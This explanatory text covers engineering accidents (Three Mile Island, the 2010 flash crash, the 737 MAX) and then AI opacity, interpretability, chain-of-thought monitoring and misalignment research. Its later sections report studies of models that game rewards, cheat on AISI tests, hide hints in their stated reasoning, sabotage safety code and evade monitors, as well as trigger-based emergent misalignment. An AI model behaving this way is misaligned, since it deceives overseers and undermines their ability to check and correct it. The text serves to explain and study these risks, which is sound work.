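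Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for Perrow's idea that nobody could have foreseen the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the company did not tell the operators at Three Mile Island. Large organisations receive many warnings and often can pick out the important one only afterwards, as Perrow's defenders can point out, but this one described the very sequence that occurred.

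### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. They spent time on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers, and at a Californian electricity company that ran a power grid and a nuclear plant.

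*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the practices that researchers credit with preventing accidents. Staff study near misses as closely as failures, and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough. Managers hire people with different backgrounds so that somebody will question the obvious explanation. A small group constantly monitors the whole system, teams practise improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations. For example, when a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, the officers diverted the planes in the air while the crew searched for it. The sailor received a commendation the next day.

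These organisations also have an answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority. Carrier crews follow the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency the person who understands the problem decides, whatever their rank.

It is harder to show that the practices cause the good record. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. If each of these occasions carries a probability p of disaster, the chance of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 30,000 safe landings rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 1 in 10,000 per landing, but forty years without a meltdown at a nuclear plant rule out only a yearly risk above about 7%.

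Records of near misses give more data, but people interpret them differently. If a sailor finds a loose tool just before a landing, the discovery may show that the safeguards work, or that the ship nearly had an accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan took the second view in his study of American nuclear command, where he found many close calls despite an apparently clean record. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its early studies could not show how many badly run organisations had equally good records through luck.

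### How Perrow could be wrong

A fair test would compare organisations that run the same technology. Perrow's view would gain support if those with high-reliability practices had no fewer accidents and near misses than the others. It would also gain support if investigators kept finding accidents in well-run organisations that were caused by combinations of failures careful analysis had missed. If most accidents came from hazards somebody had already reported, that would support his opponents.

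Commercial aviation is a difficult case for Perrow's theory. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen by roughly nine-tenths since the 1970s, while aircraft have become more automated and the skies busier. Perrow could accept this trend because he had put aircraft among the technologies worth improving, and airlines learn from millions of flights. His critics object to this flexibility. Without a measure of complexity or coupling, a supporter can explain a good record by saying that the system was less complex than it looked or that its accident has yet to come. Perrow himself later attributed the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* mainly to bad management. These judgements were reasonable, but they leave few disasters that could count as evidence against his theory.

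The claim that accidents are inevitable also means little without a rate. With a yearly risk of either 1% or one in a million, an accident is inevitable if one waits long enough, but the chance of at least one in a century is 63% in the first case and about 0.01% in the second. Perrow's theory is more useful for comparing designs, because it gives reasons to prefer those with fewer hidden connections and more time to respond.

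### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The events at Three Mile Island unfolded over more than two hours, but on 6 May 2010 computer programs that worked as written sent American share prices plunging within minutes. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate the American futures and stock markets, give the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its timeline in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

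At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule relied on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule requires selling 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the rule requires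 selling 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At its lowest point, the S&P 500 was 8.58% below the previous day's close, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

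At that moment the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause probably worked by loosening the coupling, since it stopped the rapid reselling and gave buyers time to place orders.

But it did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many trading firms had automatic pauses of their own, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. These protected each firm, but when many firms withdrew at once, sellers had even fewer buyers. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered, because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and the Dow fell by at most 9.16%.

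The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini trading, so the order's size alone does not explain the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. They recommended wider use of short trading pauses. Regulators introduced halts for individual shares, but these had side effects. During a steep fall on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts interrupted trading in shares and funds, and traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

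### Software that sets its users up to fail

The political scientist Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*) that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers concentrate too much on systems already in service. Many of the decisions that matter for safety come years earlier, when officials write the contract and engineers settle the design. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which the contractor sets the requirements first and then designs, builds and tests in that order. Users comment only near the end, when changes are expensive.

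In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's clock lost accuracy the longer the computer ran, and after 100 hours it was off by about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, so the deaths could have been prevented without discovering any new interaction between parts. They had given the correction low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

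Ding examines three other accidents in detail. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the plane was descending to attack, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display gave altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a rate indicator in the 1970s. The Navy's 153-page investigation report did not mention RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

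In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft and locked on to another American one, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which one had control. The captain often ran the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions. This made a collision more likely, although high-reliability researchers usually credit experienced people with knowing when to bypass a procedure.

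The fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles, with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers fixed the problem within 12 hours.

Each of the older theories still explains part of these accidents. The *Vincennes* crew may have asked about a track number that Aegis had just reassigned from the airliner to a distant American plane, and overlapping Patriot radars produced false missile tracks before one of the 2003 shootdowns. Perrow described unexpected interactions like these. The *McCain*'s crew was exhausted and poorly trained, as high-reliability researchers might have predicted. Ding replies that better training could not have repaired the displays, and that a software alert could have warned the *Vincennes* crew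 about the change.

The individual histories are convincing, but they do not show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. If most American military software was made that way, so was much of the software that never caused an accident. The success in Kabul was limited to one mission, in which the main danger was that a plane would take off without arrangements to refuel in the air. Ding also doubts that rapid releases would suit nuclear command systems, where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

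### Organisations that deploy AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, was among the first to apply Perrow's theory to AI in detail. He argued that many AI systems would be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear plants, because nobody fully understands how they work and they often act too fast for anyone to stop them. Software that monitors an AI for faults adds more parts that can fail. Operators may also learn little from near misses if they cannot recognise them. Maas allowed for exceptions, such as a program that advises judges on sentencing. It may be badly biased, but a court works slowly enough for people to check its advice.

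His recommendations mostly aim to loosen the coupling or reduce the complexity. They include limiting an AI's speed and autonomy outside the conditions it was built for, sharing incident reports, and using different designs so that the same fault does not occur everywhere at once.

Dietterich draws a stricter rule from high-reliability research, that AI should be deployed only where the people around it can operate reliably. In 15 trials of face recognition, police in South Wales found 234 wanted people and received 2,451 false alarms. He suggests that a team with time to check every match might manage that error rate, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed could not.

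Kroll and colleagues describe six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. They think a company makes the mistake about components when it treats a good benchmark score, or a filter that blocks harmful answers, as proof that its product is safe. The developers of one American healthcare program were worried about bias, but they used past medical spending to measure how ill patients were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs.

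They side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on whether extra safeguards help. A new safeguard is useful if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system, including the people, and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better, because it makes the system both safer and simpler.

They also reject the idea of AI as "a disaster in itself" and object to discussing risks from hypothetical future inventions, especially when this draws attention away from systems already doing harm. Their concern about attention is reasonable, as is their criticism of researchers who test a model while ignoring the company that will deploy it. But they also recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out how. Premortems are most valuable for accidents too severe to learn from afterwards, so it would be odd to exclude the largest ones. Some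 extreme scenarios also need no new invention. Maas warned of a "flash war", in which rival military systems set off an escalation that nobody intended, much as the trading programs did in 2010.

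## How opacity weakens control

The operators at Three Mile Island had many instruments but did not know that a valve was open. Their reactor was opaque to them, meaning that they could not see or understand its workings well enough to control it. Opacity damages the sensing half of the control loop. A controller who is wrong about the state of a system may choose a response that would make sense in a different situation and carry it out correctly, as the operators did when they cut off the emergency water.

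A system can be observable in the engineer's sense, meaning that its readings contain enough information to work out its state, and still be opaque because the people present cannot use that information. The crew of the *Vincennes* had the altitude readings they needed but mistakenly thought the airliner was descending.

### Secrecy, expertise, scale and scattered knowledge

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in a 2016 paper on algorithms that classify and rank. Her subjects included spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, according to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019). If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may not know why because the bank keeps its method secret, to protect its business or to stop people gaming the score. If the bank publishes the code, the applicant may lack the specialised skill to read it.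 Even an expert hired by the applicant may be unable to explain the decision because of the model's scale and form. The model may have learned to combine thousands of variables in ways that match no reason a person would give.

A disclosure law addresses the bank's secrecy, and education or expert help addresses the unreadable code. These remedies do little when experts cannot follow a learned model even with full access to it.

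Burrell's list leaves out knowledge scattered across organisations. People may hide nothing and understand the facts they hold, yet nobody has put those facts together. Specialists knew that the Patriot's clock drifted, while the soldiers at Dhahran knew how long their computer had been running. The drift was dangerous only when the computer ran for a long time. The remedy is to give somebody the job and the authority to collect such facts, but the work is dull and easy to cut.

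### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software involved was simple by modern standards, but it was opaque, mostly because of decisions about who would be told about it.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was high, they tended to push it higher. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one vane at a time. If that vane gave a high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. Five seconds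 after they released the switch, MCAS could start again, and it would keep doing so if the vane was faulty.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines reduced the price of each plane by $1 million if pilots needed additional training, Courthouse News reported. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a plan to downplay MCAS by presenting it to outsiders as part of an existing feature. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the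 FAA agreed. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds usually assumed in certification, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

An alert should also have warned pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but on most MAX aircraft it did not work, because the software enabled it only with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, put off the repair and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash.

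On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished vane to a Lion Air MAX. The vane gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself. He told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect its electric motor, and they completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

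The next morning another crew took off in the same plane as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it amid other confusing alarms. The previous day's crew knew that the cutout switches had stopped the problem, but the new pilots had not been told and did not use them. The plane hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks. But on 10 March 2019 a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. This crew did use the cutout switches. By then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

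The second crash makes it hard to blame everything on secrecy, because disclosure had given the Ethiopian pilots the name of the problem and a procedure, and that was not enough. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) described their findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. Still, better-informed regulators might have objected to the single vane years earlier, which would have helped both crews. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both vanes agree, activates only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes reduce how much pilots have to know without giving them more information.

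Even within Boeing, knowledge of MCAS was divided. The engineers who wrote the software understood it, but the House Transportation Committee found that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer had approved it without fully understanding it. He told investigators he had not known that it relied on one angle-of-attack vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

### Why developers cannot read a neural network

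An engineer can find the line in the MCAS code that compares the angle of attack with a threshold, but a trained neural network has no such line for anything its users care about. Each unit in the network multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a new signal. The network has billions of weights, and training repeatedly nudged each one in whatever direction slightly reduced the error. Nobody chose the final values, and no record explains them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, opens with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

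One might hope that each unit stands for something, so that a patient researcher could label them one by one. Mostly they don't, because networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. A network with two units can store three concepts, for example, by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

A later unit checks for a concept by multiplying the activities of the two units by that concept's two numbers, adding the products and treating any negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C each give −½, which counts as zero, so the network identifies A correctly. If A and B are both present, the activity is (½, √3/2), and the checks for A, B and C give ½, ½ and −1. The network still identifies the right two concepts, but at half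 strength.

The arrangement works well when few concepts occur together, and a given sentence involves only a tiny fraction of the concepts a language model can represent. A network with thousands of units can represent far more concepts than it has units, but this makes its activity harder to interpret. In the example, a reading of −½ on the first unit could mean B or C, and a reading of zero could mean that none of the three concepts is present or that all of them are.

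### What circuit tracing recovers

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed a method called circuit tracing to undo some of this mixing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first train a second network to imitate the first one's units with a much larger set of artificial ones, called features. For Haiku they used 30 million. Training minimises, in simplified form,

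‖y − ŷ‖² + λS,

where y is the signal the original units produced, ŷ is the imitation, and S is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. The penalty matters because a person can follow a few dozen active features but not a million. A larger λ makes the result easier to read and less accurate.

The researchers then label features by looking at the passages that activate them most. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the next word, discard the small contributions, and draw the rest as a graph. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features about capitals to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put California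 features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That is strong evidence about one step in one answer, but the method's coverage is much weaker. In a smaller, 18-layer model, an imitation built only from features chose the same next word as the original about half the time. For individual prompts, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the correction is unexplained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it does not show why the model attends to them. The Haiku researchers said they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on their choice of prompts and their idea of satisfying, so it does not mean the method explains a quarter of everything the model does.

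If a graph shows a mechanism and an intervention confirms it, the mechanism is real even if the graph leaves out much else. But a graph with no sign of deception proves very little, because the deception could be in whatever the method failed to capture. Unfortunately, people making a safety case usually want to show that something like deception is absent.

Circuit tracing also found a mismatch between how Haiku worked and how it described its work. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from the method it used.

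### What a model writes down

An explanation given after the fact is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, but many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and it is the closest thing to a record of the model's reasoning that people can read without special tools.

One reason to take monitoring of a model's written reasoning seriously is the way models are built. In the usual design, a model produces each word by passing signals once through a fixed number of layers. A late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes something down and reads it again, so a calculation with too many successive steps for one pass needs the text as working memory. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour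 than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

But a short calculation may leave no trace in a model's written reasoning. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hints. The problem may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for omitting the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

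More text can even make a monitor worse. Exame also describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged. For people too, a persuasive account of a bad action is worse than no account if it stops them from examining the action.

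Written reasoning also seems to be becoming less useful for monitoring models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that, in the institute's tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from measures acknowledged to be imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

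Developers may be able to slow this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way of training models so that their written reasoning preserves information about the output that follows. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor approves of its reasoning, by contrast, risks teaching it to write whatever wins approval. The method substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately made harder to read. In ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, both for monitors reading the text and for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal signals. It is not yet known whether the gains would hold in the largest models, under commercial pressure to keep reasoning short.

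### Control without understanding

Opacity does not rule out control, because people have controlled many things that they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift when they flew in 1903, but they had built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured the lift of around 200 small model wings.

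In each case people had a substitute for an explanation. The Wrights tested wings in moving air, the condition in which wings operate. An anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure and adjusts the dose, so errors show up in time to correct them. A controller can learn from tests and feedback what a system does over the range that matters, and can often wait until later to find out why.

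Boeing relied on much the same argument. It treated an MCAS fault as another cause of runaway stabiliser, and pilots already had a checklist for that, whatever the cause. The flight from Denpasar partly supports Boeing's argument. The crew's manual did not describe MCAS, yet they recovered because someone recognised the symptom and knew which switches to use. But Boeing misjudged how quickly an ordinary crew, distracted by other alarms, would do the same. Its own test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond, which had already put its assumption in doubt.

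The argument from experience fails when a technology is used in conditions that were not tested. The makers of thalidomide, a sedative first sold in 1957, had not tested it for effects on unborn children. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects.

When engineers don't understand a technology well, it can also be hard for them to tell whether a test resembles real use. De Havilland, which built the Comet, the first jet airliner, repeatedly pressurised a section of fuselage to check that the metal would not crack from fatigue. The section lasted about 16,000 cycles, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier put the same test section under much higher pressure to prove its strength. This had slightly stretched the metal around the points of greatest stress and made it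 more resistant to fatigue than the metal in service. They would have needed a better understanding of fatigue to know that they should use a fresh section.

Some AI systems can meet the standard that aspirin met. A hospital can test a tumour-detection program on thousands of its own chest scans, compare the results with later diagnoses, and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner. An agent that writes and runs code on a company's computers is much further from that standard. Its users will give it tasks that nobody tested, its developer may replace the model within months, and some models, unlike drugs or wings, can recognise when they are being tested.

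## Why trained AI systems do things nobody specified

Programmers write down what ordinary software should do, though their instructions may contain mistakes, whereas nobody writes down what a trained AI system should do in each situation. Its developers choose an objective, collect data and run an optimisation procedure, and then have to find out how the resulting network behaves. Any of these stages can leave a difference between what the developers wanted and what the system does.

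### From an objective to a network

An objective is a number that training raises or lowers. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, developers usually minimise the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A token's loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. A model with a low loss is good at continuing text, including false and dishonest text. Developers want a helpful assistant, but they have no formula for helpfulness, so they start with the loss, which they can measure.

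In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the results. A coding task might earn 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The developers want working code, but they reward any code that passes those tests.

The training data determine which situations the objective covers. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The networks had also learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped with X-rays from the same hospitals, because some had far more pneumonia patients than others, but the networks often did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. This could have happened even if every label in the training data was correct.

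Optimisation then adjusts the weights, usually by some version of

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula depends on why an answer is right. Many settings of the weights can give equally low losses, and the procedure stops at one that it happens to reach. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that networks differing only in their random starting point could do equally well on the standard test and quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

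Developers could in principle catch all unintended behaviour by inspecting the finished network, but methods such as circuit tracing recover only part of what the network does. Developers therefore mostly test its behaviour, and they can test only the situations they think of.

### High scores without the intended result

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means doing well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored,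 on average, about 20% more than human players.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model tackles a hard coding task honestly in 99% of attempts, and a tenth of those pass the tests. In the other 1%, it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which always passes. After each round, the developers train the model to imitate its successful attempts. The odds of cheating then rise tenfold per round, from 1:99 to 10:99, 100:99 and 1,000:99, so cheating goes from 1% of attempts to 91% in three rounds. If nine-tenths of honest attempts had passed, cheating would still be below 2% after three rounds. Real training methods are more complicated, but the example shows why hard tasks are riskier. When honest attempts rarely pass, cheating makes up a larger share of the successful attempts that the model is trained to imitate.

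The developers could add a check that catches 95% of the cheating and scores it zero. In the hard version of the example, the odds of cheating would then halve each round. But if the model has several ways to cheat, training will favour whichever ones the check misses. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that reinforcement learning may also inadvertently train models to evade their monitors.

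Specification gaming still occurs in the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill by having models search for a hidden string in a simulated computer system, with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

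When AISI asked the models about what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have really misunderstood the rules. If so, clearer rules would prevent some of the cheating. Asking a model whether it cheated is still a poor way to find out.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

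Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The system learns to do well in training and stays competent in new conditions, but there it pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant to teach.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But in every training level the coin was at the far right. When they moved it, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the program could not have learned from the reward which one the researchers intended.

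Anyone who watched the boat going round in circles could see that something was wrong, but the program in *CoinRun* looked perfect until the conditions changed. Varying the training data helps. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the program became much better at finding it. But they knew which coincidence to remove, and the training data of a general-purpose model contain an unknown number of them. For example, developers train agents largely in simulated computer systems, where no real person can come to harm. A model that learned to treat everyone it met as part of the exercise would lose no reward there.

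### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more broadly than the training data would suggest. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

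The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values like these. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers had picked those eight questions because they showed the effect well, but on a larger set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

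*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the control experiments. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Insecure code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment. The misalignment seems to have depended on examples implying that the assistant was deceiving a user who trusted it.

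In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The resulting model answered the open questions normally unless they contained it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Researchers whom Betley's team surveyed before publication had not expected the main result. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) then reproduced it with different data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% in newer models.

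These experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they do not show that ordinary training has the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of misalignment. When asked to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. As in *CoinRun*, the trained behaviour held in conditions like those of the training but not elsewhere.

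MacDiarmid's team also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. As in the educational control, the same behaviour led to less misalignment when it no longer implied bad intent.

A common explanation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. A malicious assistant is more likely than an honest one to write code with a concealed flaw, so training on such code could strengthen a general tendency to write as a malicious character would. Researchers at OpenAI found some direct evidence for this in 2025. A pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona" was stronger in the misaligned models, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the original behaviour.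 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misalignment more to the erosion of earlier safety training.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why the models did not learn only to give bad medical advice. A model could learn this narrow lesson, but only if the researchers added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the general change was easier to reach and fitted the data more efficiently. These explanations are compatible, but none yet lets a developer calculate how far the effects of a new dataset will spread.

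### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI models gain new abilities without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, a looser sense than Bedau's weak emergence. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

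Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the improvement was smooth. They also made abilities seem to appear abruptly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

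If a model gets each step of a 10-step task right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then the chance of getting the whole task right is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 10 steps are right |
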